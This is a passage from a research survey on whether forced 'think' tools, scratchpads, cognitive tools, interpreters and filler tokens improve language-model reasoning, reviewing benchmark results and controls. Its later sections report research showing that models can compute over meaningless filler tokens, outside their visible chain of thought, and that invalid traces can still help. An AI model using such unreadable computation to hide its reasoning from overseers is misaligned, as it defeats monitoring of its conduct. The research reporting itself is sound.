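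In 2025, Anthropic tested its "think" tool on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that could run with or without extended thinking, the company's name for native reasoning. It used τ-bench, in which a model acts as a customer service agent that talks to a simulated customer, follows a written policy and changes records in a database. The score is the proportion of tasks the model completes correctly on one attempt.

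On airline tasks, the score rose from 0.370 with neither the tool nor extended thinking to 0.570 with the tool and an optimised prompt, which gave examples of how to reason about customers' requests. Anthropic did not report a test of that prompt without the tool, so the gain could come from the examples, the tool or the combination. Without the prompt, the tool scored about the same as extended thinking, above the baseline but well below 0.570. Extended thinking was also tested without the examples, so the higher score with the tool and prompt does not show that the tool works better than extended thinking.

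The retail tasks give a cleaner estimate because they involved no special prompt. The tool raised the score on them from 0.783 to 0.812. On SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix, Anthropic reports an average improvement of 1.6% from a similar tool, based on 30 runs with it and 144 without. The company saw no benefit on tasks that needed only one tool call or several parallel calls, or on simple instructions with few constraints.

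Anthropic later added a note to the same post recommending extended thinking over the tool in most cases, because extended thinking had improved and offered "better integration and performance". The post gives no figures for this. One likely reason for the change is that newer Claude models can reason natively partway through a response. When the tool was introduced, extended thinking took place before the response began, whereas Claude could call the tool later, after seeing the result of a database lookup. Some researchers have kept the tool. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) treats it as a private channel for deliberation and tests its value by removing it.

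Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *Capable yet Parsimonious* that several frontier models with native reasoning off or minimal came close to their native-reasoning accuracy when they used a scratchpad tool.

### NeuReasoner and the limits of prompting

A scratchpad leaves the model to decide what kind of reasoning to write. Javadov, Aitkazinov and colleagues (2026), in *NeuReasoner*, instead gave Qwen3 models a menu of reasoning steps and compared the result with the same models' native reasoning. Their system works in rounds:

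1. The model reads the question and the results so far. It either gives a final answer or chooses two prompts from the menu and writes an instruction for each.
2. One prompt directs attention to a kind of information, such as the wording of the question, its logical structure, what other people believe or how a situation might develop.
3. The other asks for a reasoning move, such as stating the issue, exposing assumptions, dividing the question, proposing an answer, checking it or reopening the inquiry.
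4. A program sends the two prompts to the same model in separate calls. Each call sees the original question and its instruction, but not the rest of the conversation.
5. The program returns both outputs, and the next round begins.

The rounds are optional because the model can answer at any point, although its instructions warn it not to answer on confidence alone. Each round takes three calls, and one decision took between 11 and 39 calls.

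The main test was CogBench, a set of seven experiments from cognitive psychology. A score of 0 corresponds to random choices and 1 to average human performance, and scores can fall outside this range. The table gives the averages for models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

| Task | What the model has to do | Reasoning off | Native reasoning | NeuReasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic reasoning | Combine prior odds with new evidence | 0.83 | 1.60 | 1.59 |
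| Instrumental learning | Learn from feedback which option pays more | 0.80 | 0.78 | 1.36 |
| Two-step task | Make a first choice that leads to a good second one | 0.22 | 1.04 | 1.37 |
| Horizon task | Balance trying new options against using known ones | 1.14 | 1.32 | 3.12 |
| Temporal discounting | Choose between smaller rewards now and larger ones later | −1.49 | 0.47 | 2.42 |
| Restless bandit | Choose between machines whose payouts change | 0.30 | 1.05 | 0.87 |
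| Balloon task | Decide whether to risk inflating a balloon further | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

NeuReasoner averaged 1.55 over all seven tasks, against 0.92 for native reasoning and 0.26 with reasoning off. Much of its lead comes from the horizon and temporal discounting tasks, where scores vary far more than on the others. Without those two, NeuReasoner averages 1.07 and native reasoning 0.93. Still, a set of prompts brought a model with reasoning off to roughly the level of its trained reasoning on tasks far from mathematics.

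The two tasks on which native reasoning did better both involve risk or changing conditions. Javadov and colleagues conclude that prompting alone has trouble reproducing this kind of decision-making. But NeuReasoner fell behind only in the two larger models, which complicates that conclusion. On the restless bandit, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.85 with NeuReasoner and 0.61 with native reasoning, while the 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.86 and 1.18. On the balloon task, all the models performed so far below humans that neither method can be said to work.

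Javadov and colleagues tested whether the gains came simply from making more calls by giving the plain model the same number. In one version, it answered many times and the program took the majority answer. In the other, it repeatedly reconsidered its previous answer. Neither version matched NeuReasoner on most tasks. This comparison controls for the number of calls but not for the amount of text. A direct answer in these tasks is only one or two tokens long, so a majority vote over 39 answers uses fewer than a hundred output tokens, while NeuReasoner generated an average of 3,900 to 9,000 per decision, depending on the model. Native reasoning generated a comparable amount, about 5,600 to 6,000, but NeuReasoner cost two to seven times as much because each call has to process its prompts again.

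On mathematics and programming, the results depended heavily on model size. With 32 billion parameters, NeuReasoner scored 82.2% on MATH-500, compared with 79.7% for native reasoning. It was slightly ahead on two sets of competition problems and slightly behind on programming. With 8 billion parameters, it scored 29.2% on the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 74.4% for native reasoning. On MATH-500 and the easier competition set, it did worse than the same model with reasoning off and no extra prompts.

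The close match at 32 billion parameters deserves some suspicion. NeuReasoner could run Python in these tests, while the model using native reasoning apparently could not. With native reasoning, the larger model also scored lower than the smaller one on all three mathematics benchmarks, including 63.3% against 74.4% on AIME. A model four times the size would normally do better, so the score that NeuReasoner matched may understate what the larger model can do.

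### Cognitive tools for non-reasoning models

Models that have never had reasoning training are a harder test of the fourth premise. In *Eliciting Reasoning in Language Models with Cognitive Tools*, Ebouky, Bartezzaghi and Rigotti (2025) gave such models four tools that each perform one reasoning operation. A call sends the relevant material to the same model with a prompt written for that tool, and the output goes back into the original context.

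"Understand question" identifies the mathematical concepts in a problem, lists the given information and suggests theorems that might help. "Recall related" produces two or three similar problems with worked solutions from the model's own memory. "Examine answer" looks for mistakes in the reasoning so far and checks the proposed answer against the problem's conditions. "Backtracking" divides the reasoning into steps, finds where it went wrong and proposes other directions. The prompts for the first three tell the model not to solve the problem itself.

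These tools are more than scratchpads because they return new text that the model wrote under different instructions and with less other material in view. But the text came from the same weights, so the tools add no outside knowledge. If the model uses "examine answer" on the earphone claim, the checking prompt might lead it to notice the fault clause, but it would still be applying the same understanding of the policy.

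The table shows accuracy on a single attempt, in per cent. For the four open models, the figures are averages over repeated runs.

| Model | AIME 2024, alone | AIME 2024, with tools | MATH500, alone | MATH500, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.8 | 8.8 | 43.2 | 50.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.5 | 14.6 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 17.2 | 32.1 | 74.1 | 81.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.1 | 29.8 | 57.0 | 74.7 |
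| GPT-4.1 | 26.7 | 43.3 | not reported | not reported |

The two largest open models roughly doubled their AIME scores, while the two small ones gained two or three points. Qwen2.5 7B's gain is about as large as the measurement uncertainty. Small models may gain less because they cannot check or redirect their work well, even when prompted to.

GPT-4.1's result with cognitive tools attracted attention because it nearly equalled the 44.6% of o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The tools raised the number of problems solved from eight to 13, on a test of only 30, so chance could account for part of the gain. The comparison with reasoning models is also from 2025 and out of date. In the tests by Javadov and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, which is small enough to run on a single graphics card, scored 74.4% on the same problems with native reasoning, and the strongest current models are far better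 still. Nobody has shown that cognitive tools can bring a non-reasoning model close to a current reasoning model.

### How much of the gain came from the tools

For the baseline in this experiment, Ebouky and colleagues put only the instruction "Solve the math problem" in front of each question. When they gave the model tools, they also gave it a long system prompt that told it to solve problems thoughtfully, never to answer without reasoning and not to give up, and that promised it a million dollars for a correct solution. A fairer baseline would have used these instructions without the tools.

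The tool condition also allowed the model to generate code, but a rule in the prompt limited Python to calling the tools, so it is unclear how much calculation the code did. If it did any, part of the gain on competition mathematics came from exact arithmetic rather than better deliberation.

Results for the individual tools add to the doubt. On a separate set of 50 mathematics questions, Llama 3.3 70B scored 52.8% alone. Adding a single tool raised its score to 79.5% for "understand question", 78.2% for "backtracking", 75.1% for "recall related" and 74.9% for "examine answer". Restating a question and looking for errors in a finished solution are different operations, yet they helped about equally. Something that all four conditions shared, such as the system prompt, probably accounts for much of the improvement.

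The closest thing to a control is cognitive prompting, an earlier method by Kramer and Baumann that uses no tools. The model follows a single prompt with eight steps in a fixed order, from restating the problem to checking the solution. Ebouky and colleagues compared cognitive prompting with their tools on the same 50 questions.

| Model | Alone | Cognitive prompting | Cognitive tools |
|---|---|---|---|
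| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.8 | 74.0 | 80.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.9 | 47.1 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.6 | 82.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.8 | 66.0 | 80.0 |

Cognitive prompting alone produced about half the tools' gain for Llama 3.3 70B and none for the two small models, which the tools still helped. Ebouky and colleagues attribute the advantage of tools to modularity, meaning that each operation gets its own prompt and a clean context, and the model can choose the order. That is plausible, but the eight-step cognitive prompt lacked the encouraging instructions and the option of writing code, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of modularity either.

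If modularity is what matters, the result weakens the case for forcing a model to write a plain note, because a scratchpad provides neither a separate context nor a specific task. It is closer to cognitive prompting than to cognitive tools, and it gives even less guidance than the eight-step prompt.

### Notes inside an ordinary tool call

A developer can also ask for reasoning inside a call the model has to make anyway. *Think-Augmented Function Calling* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adds a "think" field to the arguments of ordinary tools. The model writes its reasoning in this field, then fills in the real arguments, and a program removes the reasoning before running the tool. Because the reasoning comes first, the arguments can depend on it, just as an answer depends on a chain of thought.

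The method adds a separate note to each complicated argument. A refund tool, for example, could have one note on the delivery date and another on whether the fault clause applies, each written just before the value it is meant to support.

Wei and colleagues tested seven non-reasoning models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, on ToolBench, a collection of tasks that require calls to real web services. Every model completed more tasks with the extra "think" field, with gains ranging from 1.7 percentage points for GPT-4o to 2.5 for Qwen2.5-7B. These gains are much smaller than those from cognitive tools, partly because the models already alternated between written reasoning and tool calls without the field, so the notes only added to existing deliberation. The researchers had also refined the descriptions of the "think" fields over five rounds of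 feedback, which may account for part of the gains.

GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the arguments written with notes in 69.6% of comparisons and those written without them in 18.2%. The gain in completed tasks was small by comparison, which suggests that many of the improvements were cosmetic, or at least did not determine whether the task succeeded.

*GSM-Agent* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) had models search a database for the facts needed to solve school arithmetic problems. Models that more often returned to an earlier line of search tended to be more accurate. Adding a tool that encouraged them to return worked better than forcing them to interact with the database for more rounds.

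### What happens when the note is compulsory

*Thinking Is Not Telling* (Li, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of forced calls. Five models were given a "think" tool with one free-text argument and had to call it before every step. The tool only kept the note in the model's context and hid it from the customer. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, first without the tool and then with the forced call, on the retail and airline parts of τ-bench and on a set of phone tasks.

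| Model | Retail | Airline | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.1 → 59.7 | 43.3 → 35.3 | 39.3 → 41.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.3 → 65.5 | 44.0 → 52.0 | 46.7 → 45.2 |
| GPT-5 | 74.8 → 69.6 | 50.7 → 42.0 | 24.9 → 28.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 71.0 → 63.5 | 50.0 → 49.3 | 41.5 → 41.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.8 → 66.7 | 45.3 → 40.7 | 38.1 → 37.1 |

The forced call lowered the score in 10 of the 15 comparisons. Some of the differences are small enough to be noise, but four of the five models lost between four and eight points on retail tasks, the kind on which the optional tool had helped Claude.

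Li and colleagues offer an explanation that concerns conversation more than reasoning. In one retail task, a customer wants to cancel a garden hose from a larger order, but the shop can only cancel whole orders. Without the tool, GPT-4o told the customer about this restriction, and the customer decided to keep the order. With the forced note, GPT-4o privately listed what it needed to confirm, then asked only for the reason for cancelling. The customer gave one and agreed to the cancellation without learning that it would cancel the whole order.

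To test this explanation, they took failed conversations from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 and rewrote the agent's last message before its first relevant change to the database. They then let each conversation continue and counted how often that change was now correct. Making the message longer without adding information corrected 6.1% of cases, and adding material from the agent's own private note corrected 6.5%. Adding information the agent had given in a successful conversation without the tool corrected 11.7%, and adding material from a note in a successful conversation with the tool corrected 16.4%.

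These figures bear on the fourth premise. The notes in the failed conversations contained little that would have helped even if the customer had seen them, though the same models sometimes wrote useful notes on the same tasks. The experiment deliberately selected failures, so it does not show how often a typical note is useless. Most cases remained wrong after every kind of rewriting, so missing information can explain only some of the failures.

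Instructing the models to tell the customer as much as possible recovered part of the loss. Across retail and airline tasks, the instruction raised GPT-4o's score with the forced note from 52.3% to 57.6%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 59.2% to 62.6%. With the same instruction but no tool, the models scored 60.6% and 64.8%. So the forced note still lowered scores by two or three points, even with an instruction meant to fix the problem the researchers thought it caused.

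### Does earlier training explain the difference?

The results so far suggest that scratchpads and similar tools work better for models with reasoning training. The clearest comparison is between Qwen models of similar size from the two experiments that used the 2024 AIME problems. The figures are percentages.

| Model | Reasoning training | Without added tools or prompts | With them | Native reasoning |
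|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | No | 12.5 | 14.6 (cognitive tools) | None |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes, but switched off | 25.6 | 29.2 (NeuReasoner) | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | No | 17.2 | 32.1 (cognitive tools) | None |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes, but switched off | 36.7 | 69.1 (NeuReasoner) | 63.3 |

At both sizes, the reasoning model with its reasoning off and no cognitive tools did better than the non-reasoning model with the tools. One would expect this if reasoning training leaves a skill in the weights that remains partly available when reasoning is off. At 32 billion parameters, the reasoning model also gained about twice as many points from the tools as the non-reasoning model did.

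However, size seems to matter at least as much as training. Both small models gained less than four points, although one had learned to reason and the other had not. Qwen3-8B scores 74.4% with native reasoning, so its weights can produce good solutions to these problems, but NeuReasoner's prompts recovered almost none of that ability from the same weights. A trained skill may therefore depend on the channel in which the model practised it, even though a scratchpad and a reasoning channel are equivalent in theory. NeuReasoner also divides the work into short, separate reports, and a small model might have done better with one uninterrupted note.

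The table cannot show that reasoning training caused the larger gain at 32 billion parameters, because Qwen3 also differs from Qwen2.5 in its pretraining, and NeuReasoner is a more elaborate system than cognitive tools and had a Python interpreter. The forced-call experiment used the same tool for all its models, and the advantage of training disappears there. The compulsory note lowered the scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which had no reasoning training, by an average of 1.9 points, and those of the other three models, which had it, by an average of 2.3 points. Those three may have had less to gain, since some of them could have been reasoning natively before they wrote the note.

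Docker's software for building agents includes a "think" tool, which Docker recommends mainly for models without native reasoning and calls unnecessary for others. Anthropic gives similar advice about models with native reasoning. Docker's recommendation for models without it is less certain, because a model that hasn't been trained to reason most needs a place to deliberate but may also be the least able to use one.

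The developer's instructions about what to write may matter more than whether the call is compulsory. The largest improvement with a plain scratchpad, on Anthropic's airline tasks, came with worked examples of how to reason about that domain. Brief hints helped much less. When Li and colleagues changed the tool's description to ask the model to consider either its next action or what the customer needed to know, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 improved by up to about three points but still scored lower than they did without the tool. For refund claims, a shop could write examples that check every clause, including the exception for faults. The model would then follow steps that a person had worked out in advance. This is useful for a policy with three clauses, but such steps are much harder to supply for a problem that nobody has solved.

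## Does the gain come from the writing, the tool's result or the extra tokens?

A scratchpad returns nothing useful, so its result cannot explain any benefit. Most other tools return information, such as a date, part of an image or a program's output. When a model does better after calling one of these tools, the result may have supplied information the model lacked. But writing the call may also have made the model work through the problem, or the extra tokens may have given it more computation before its answer.

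### A control for each explanation

In the notation used earlier, the model writes a call c, receives a result o and draws its answer from p(y | x, c, o). Researchers can change c and o separately and check whether the gain remains.

| Explanation | Control | What should happen if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The result helps | Keep the call, but return an empty or false result | The gain disappears |
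| The writing helps | Keep the tool, but forbid the written thought | The gain disappears |
| The extra tokens help | Replace the thought with meaningless filler of equal length | The gain remains |

Suppose the shop's refund tool takes the model's written reasoning as input and returns the delivery date. We can test whether the date improves the model's decisions by having the tool return a blank, and whether the content of the reasoning does by making the model write "1 2 3 4" instead. If decisions stay just as good after either change, the part that was replaced was not what helped.

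All three controls have side effects. A false date shows whether the model relies on the tool, but it can overstate the tool's benefit, because a model may do worse with wrong information than with none. A model trained to expect results may do worse with an empty one merely because it is unfamiliar. Forbidding the written thought also removes its tokens, so a drop in accuracy could come from losing the writing or the extra tokens. Replacing the thought with filler tokens would help separate the two.

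### Problems where the result matters most

In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) disabled a tool that had just worked. They generated their problems at random to make sure they were out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the training data. Each problem has a hidden formula made of many terms. Each term has an on-off switch and three of 12 variables, and it counts when its switch is on and all three variables equal 1. The formula outputs 1 if an odd number of terms count. The model gets the first g terms and 32 example rows with their outputs, and it has to name the three variables in the next term. There are 220 possible answers, so a random guess is right 0.45% of the time.

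For each row, the model works out which known terms count and cancels their effect on the output. In every row that still gives 1, all three missing variables must be on, so the answer is the variables that are on in all of these rows. Each step is simple, and the difficulty comes from the amount of work, which grows with g. The table shows how often two frontier models, both reasoning at high effort, found the next term with and without a tool for running code.

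| Known terms | Sol 5.6, no code | Sol 5.6, with code | Claude Opus 4.8, no code | Claude Opus 4.8, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Occasional mistakes on single terms could account for most of this collapse. About half the switches are on in each row, so a model writing out the solution has to check roughly 16g terms, which is 240 at g = 15 and 4,080 at g = 255. A model that gets each check right 99.9% of the time would finish without a mistake in 79% of attempts at g = 15 and 2% at g = 255.

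The table alone does not show that running the code caused the gain. Writing a program might help a model organise its thoughts, and the tool also gave it several turns to revise. Koplow and colleagues therefore ran a control with two smaller reasoning models, the 4-billion and 30-billion-parameter Thinking versions of Qwen3. Each model first solved a step with 31 known terms by running code. The researchers left the whole exchange in the context, including the successful program and its output. They then told the model it could no longer run code and gave it the next step, with one attempt and up to three revisions.

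Accuracy fell to chance. The smaller model was right in 0.2% of 500 trials at first and in none after its revisions, and the larger model stayed at 0.4% throughout. Having a correct program in the context did not help a model that had to work out its output without running it. Token counts do not explain the gain from the tool either. With 31 known terms, the models used at most about 35% more tokens with the tool than without it, and the larger model often used fewer.

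The control shows that writing alone was not enough for these problems, but it was still necessary because the interpreter could only run what the model wrote. With 127 known terms, the larger model often needed only one program, while the smaller one had to run its code, look at the output and fix the program several times. The researchers did not repeat the control on the frontier models.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, found a similar gap in puzzles where the model must turn one ordering into another by swapping neighbouring items. On puzzles that need more than 20 swaps, twelve models solved between 17% and 42% by written reasoning and between 76% and 94% when they could call a solver. Encouraging the models to reason for longer added only about one percentage point. Telling them the number of swaps in the shortest solution added between four and seven points.

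This gap is the most that a tool could contribute, because the solver did the entire puzzle. The model only had to pass the puzzle on and copy out the answer, and its remaining failures were mistakes in formatting and copying. Guo and colleagues estimate that written reasoning falls below 50% accuracy at between 19 and 31 steps, which they call the deterministic horizon. The solver did better at every depth they measured, so delegation already helped before the horizon. Their estimate describes the models they tested, such as GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Opus 4.5. In a more recent test by Lee, two models followed 1,000 given room swaps by reasoning alone without an error.

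### Python and problems that need insight

Both of these tasks are almost entirely exact bookkeeping, which a program should do well. Lin and Xu, whose theorems about interpreters came up earlier, also asked whether Python helps with problems that depend more on finding an idea than on calculation. They trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning to use an interpreter and compared it with Qwen3-8B working in text. Omni-MATH-512 is their selection of 512 very hard olympiad problems, and the figures are percentages.

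| Benchmark | pass@1, text | pass@1, Python | pass@256, text | pass@256, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3 | 78.3 | 90.0 | 96.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8 | 68.4 | 86.7 | 96.7 |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 35.9 | 51.3 | 68.4 | 82.0 |

These curves do not meet as the number of attempts grows, unlike those that Yue and colleagues drew for models without tools. At 256 attempts, the AIME differences are only two or three problems, but on Omni-MATH the model with Python solved 79 problems that the text model never solved and missed nine that the text model solved.

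Gemini 2.5 Pro then rated each Omni-MATH problem from 1 (purely abstract) to 5 (directly solvable with a textbook algorithm). Python helped most with the algorithmic problems. On problems rated 2.5 or lower, the model with Python still led by about nine points at 256 attempts.

The transcripts suggest how a calculation can help with an abstract problem. In one problem, the model had to count the pairs (m, n), with both numbers up to 100, for which a polygon with m sides of one length and n sides of another can be inscribed in a circle. It derived an equation in ordinary text, then wrote a program that tested all 10,000 pairs and counted 940. In another problem, it guessed a bound from a simple case, then tried other cases numerically and used the results as evidence about which idea to pursue before it attempted a proof.

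Lin and Xu's comparison does not isolate the effect of the tool's result, though. The model with Python had received extra reinforcement learning, while the text results appear to come from Qwen3-8B without it. Lin and Xu also never disabled code execution, so the Python model's lead could come partly from the extra training or from the habit of stating a problem precisely enough to program it.

In *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of training and tool use separately. They ran four versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 60 AIME problems: the base model and a model trained by reinforcement learning, each with text alone and with code. Code raised pass@k, and the base model needed only a prompt to use it. As the number of attempts grew, however, the untrained models caught up with the trained ones or overtook them. So a tool can let a model solve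 more problems within a given number of attempts, while reinforcement learning with that tool still mostly makes the model succeed more often on problems it could already solve. These results support Lin and Xu on the value of the interpreter, but they make it harder to draw conclusions from their comparison between a trained model and an untrained one.

### Tool calls that help without a result

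Some models that work with images can call a tool to crop or enlarge part of a picture. In *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the returned image matters. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model, on 65,000 examples of such tool use. In one version, every call returned the cropped image. In the other, the model wrote the same kind of call but received only a line saying that the image had been skipped. They withheld the images in both training and testing, so this version of the model never learned to expect them. The table gives average accuracy over six visual benchmarks, calculated from their results.

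| Version of the model | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original model, answering directly | 73.9 |
| Original model, asked to use tools | 60.8 |
| Trained to use tools, images returned | 69.8 |
| Trained to use tools, images withheld | 71.2 |

Withholding the images did not hurt performance on average. Shao and colleagues conclude that the useful part of the call is the text, which describes what to look for and where. To see which parts of the text mattered, they trained three more versions on a smaller set of 9,500 examples and tested them on three of the benchmarks. The version with both the reasoning and the cropping code averaged 73.1%, the one without the code 66.3%, and the one without the reasoning 61.8%.

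The top row of the larger table shows that the original model did better answering directly than either trained version did with tools. Asking the original model to use tools had lowered its score by 13 points, and training recovered most of that loss. The experiment therefore shows which part of a tool call a model needs once it has to make one, but it doesn't show a reason to add the tool.

The setting also favours the written part, because a cropped image comes from a picture the model already has in its context. The crop gives the model a second look but no new facts, whereas a database lookup can return something the model didn't have, such as a delivery date.

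A scratchpad ablation on ARC-AGI-1 supports writing as a source of the gain. In each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, the solver has to work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* used DeepSeek V3.2, a reasoning model, with its native reasoning switched off.

The system first runs the model five times as "explorers", which look for patterns and summarise them. Other runs, called "definers", then read the summaries and write a Python program for the rule. When both kinds had a scratchpad tool, the system solved 57.50% of 400 puzzles within two submitted answers. Without the definers' scratchpad, it solved 51.75%, which is 23 fewer puzzles, or a drop of 5.75 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 9).

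This probably underestimates what writing contributes, because the ablation removed only one place to write. The explorers kept their scratchpads, and the definers could still explain themselves in a field of the tool that submits their program. A simpler comparison in the same project removed more of the writing. The model solved 15.5% of the puzzles when it had to produce the finished grid in a single call. It solved 30% when the required format put a reasoning field, much like a forced note, before the grid and the prompt told the model to use it.

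Neither comparison shows that the content of the notes was responsible for the gain. Removing the scratchpad also cut the system's cost by 32%, so the model was generating fewer tokens. The ablation did not include a condition that replaced the notes with filler.

### What meaningless tokens can add

Filler tokens are text that is the same for every question, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100. They contain no information about the problem, but the network still performs a forward pass's worth of computation at each one and can use the results at later positions.

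Filler adds a different kind of computation from a chain of thought. A program can supply all the filler in advance, so the model can process it together with the question in one pass. This lets the model compute at more positions in parallel, but it adds no sequential steps. In the room-swap problem, a thousand dots would not record who was in which room after the first swap. Filler should therefore help mainly with problems that divide into parts the model can work on in parallel.

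Early experiments found that extra tokens alone did not help ordinary models. In 2023, *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* reported that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did no better when they wrote irrelevant text before answering. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that small transformers can learn to use filler on certain parallel problems if they are trained specifically to do so. It left open whether larger models might learn this without such training.

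Extra tokens apparently can help on their own. In December 2025, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* found that counting upwards before the answer raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on fairly easy competition mathematics from 45% to 51%, even though the model could not write any reasoning.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found larger gains in two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, neither of which was trained with reinforcement learning for chains of thought. The figures are percentages of correct answers without and with filler.

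| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall a number, such as Mozart's age at death, and add another | 54 → 72 | not reported |
| Recall two numbers and add them | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
| Give a certain letter of a name the model has to recall | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| Solve a short chain of equations | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

Dots, numbers in order and letters in order worked about equally well as filler, while scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question did not help, as one would expect if the model uses the extra positions to process the question. Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, also gained from filler when its reasoning was suppressed, even when it wrote the filler itself.

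Brauer and colleagues then looked at what the network computes at these filler positions. When a question required two facts and their sum, they could read the facts from the activations over the dots, and the sum appeared just before the answer. To test whether the model used this information, they copied the activations over the dots from one question into the model while it processed another. With 100 dots, the model then gave the first question's exact answer in 13% of cases, which would not happen if the dots' activations were unrelated to the answer.

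With filler tokens, the pattern on the equations resembled a direct answer spread over more positions. When the model wrote out its steps instead, each intermediate value appeared right before the model wrote it. Filler and written reasoning therefore seem to help in different ways, even when both raise accuracy on the same task.

The benefit of filler is also unreliable. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 frontier models with up to 17 kinds of filler on arithmetic, multiplication and counting variables in code. The largest gain was 13 points. For Qwen3-235B, every kind helped with counting variables, but none helped with multi-step arithmetic. On multiplication, the kinds that hurt accuracy most with no worked examples in the prompt helped most with ten. Lists of animals or fruits made Qwen3.5-397B abandon the required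 answer format, and its accuracy on multiplication dropped to nearly zero.

One of their controls suggests that filler can help in ways other than providing extra computation. They blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them, so nothing computed there could depend on the question. Filler still improved performance on multiplication when the prompt had no worked examples, so it must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how the model distributed its attention. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) offers a related explanation, that meaningless tokens shift the network's activations into a more useful range. Because a filler control can change more than the amount of computation, researchers should try several kinds before drawing a conclusion.

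Baherwani and colleagues also tried to train Qwen3-235B to make better use of filler. Reinforcement learning gave it strong preferences for particular tokens but no benefit that lasted into testing, and supervised fine-tuning did no better. In their experiments, filler did not match an ordinary chain of thought. As of late 2026, extra tokens alone can explain modest gains on short problems, and occasionally large ones, but not the gains that reasoning models get from thousands of tokens of reasoning.

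### Longer and corrupted reasoning

Another way to test the token explanation is to compare reasoning texts that differ in length but not in substance. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang, 2026) sampled many answers from each of 25 models and paired shorter and longer ones that followed the same plan for the same question. In the independently trained reasoning models, the extra length made practically no difference to accuracy. In other models, when the longer answers were more accurate, the extra text tended to contain checks. Because the models wrote both texts, this comparison avoids the unfamiliar prompts that make filler experiments hard to interpret.

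*Beyond Semantics* (2025) found that the reasoning does not have to make sense to help. It trained some models on reasoning traces taken from other problems, so the steps had no connection with the question. These models produced invalid reasoning but solved more problems than models trained on the correct traces. In some cases, reinforcement learning also raised the accuracy of models trained on correct traces while making their reasoning less valid.

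That result shows what training can achieve, but an existing model might not do as well with a nonsensical note. A model trained on mismatched traces may learn to solve the problem within its forward passes, or to use the text in a way readers cannot follow. The result does show that a sensible-looking note is not necessarily useful. The only way to find out whether a note contributes is to change it and see whether the answer changes.

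### Where the gain comes from in each kind of task

| Task | Evidence | Most likely source of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Long exact calculations | Accuracy fell to chance when Koplow and colleagues disabled execution | The result, which depends on a well-written program |
| Long rearrangement puzzles | A solver beat written reasoning at every depth that Guo and colleagues measured | The result |
| Competition mathematics with Python | Lin and Xu and Deng and colleagues compared text with code, but did not disable execution | Probably the result, with an unknown share from writing and training |
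| Questions about an image already in the context | Shao and colleagues withheld the returned images without loss | The writing, though direct answers did better still |
| Finding the rule in a grid puzzle | Removing a scratchpad cost 5.75 points | The writing or its extra tokens |
| Short recall and arithmetic without written steps | Brauer and colleagues and Baherwani and colleagues added filler | The extra tokens, in some models and formats |

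The tool's result matters most when the model could not have produced it reliably, because the calculation is too long or the fact is not in its context. Writing matters more when the context already contains everything needed and the model has to select and combine it. This is true of the earphone claim, where the prompt contains the policy and all the dates. If the customer had not given the delivery date, the tool's result would matter most, because the model would have to look the date up.

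### One word for two interventions

Developers use the word "tool" for anything a model can call, but a call can have two separate effects. It can change what the model writes before it answers, and it can add material the model did not write. A scratchpad has only the first effect, while an application that looks up the delivery date and puts it in the prompt has only the second, without any call. A call to an interpreter has both, but they do not simply add up, because the output depends on the quality of the program the model wrote. In the circuit problems, the models needed both effects, so it would make little sense to ask what percentage of the gain came from each.

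The argument that a forced tool call approximates deliberation is about what the model writes. Successes with interpreters, solvers and databases are therefore poor evidence for it, because the tool's result could explain the gain. For example, if a shop forces its model to call a refund tool and the model's decisions improve, the reason may only be that the tool returned a date the model didn't have before.

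## How do reasoning and non-reasoning models differ when both have tools?

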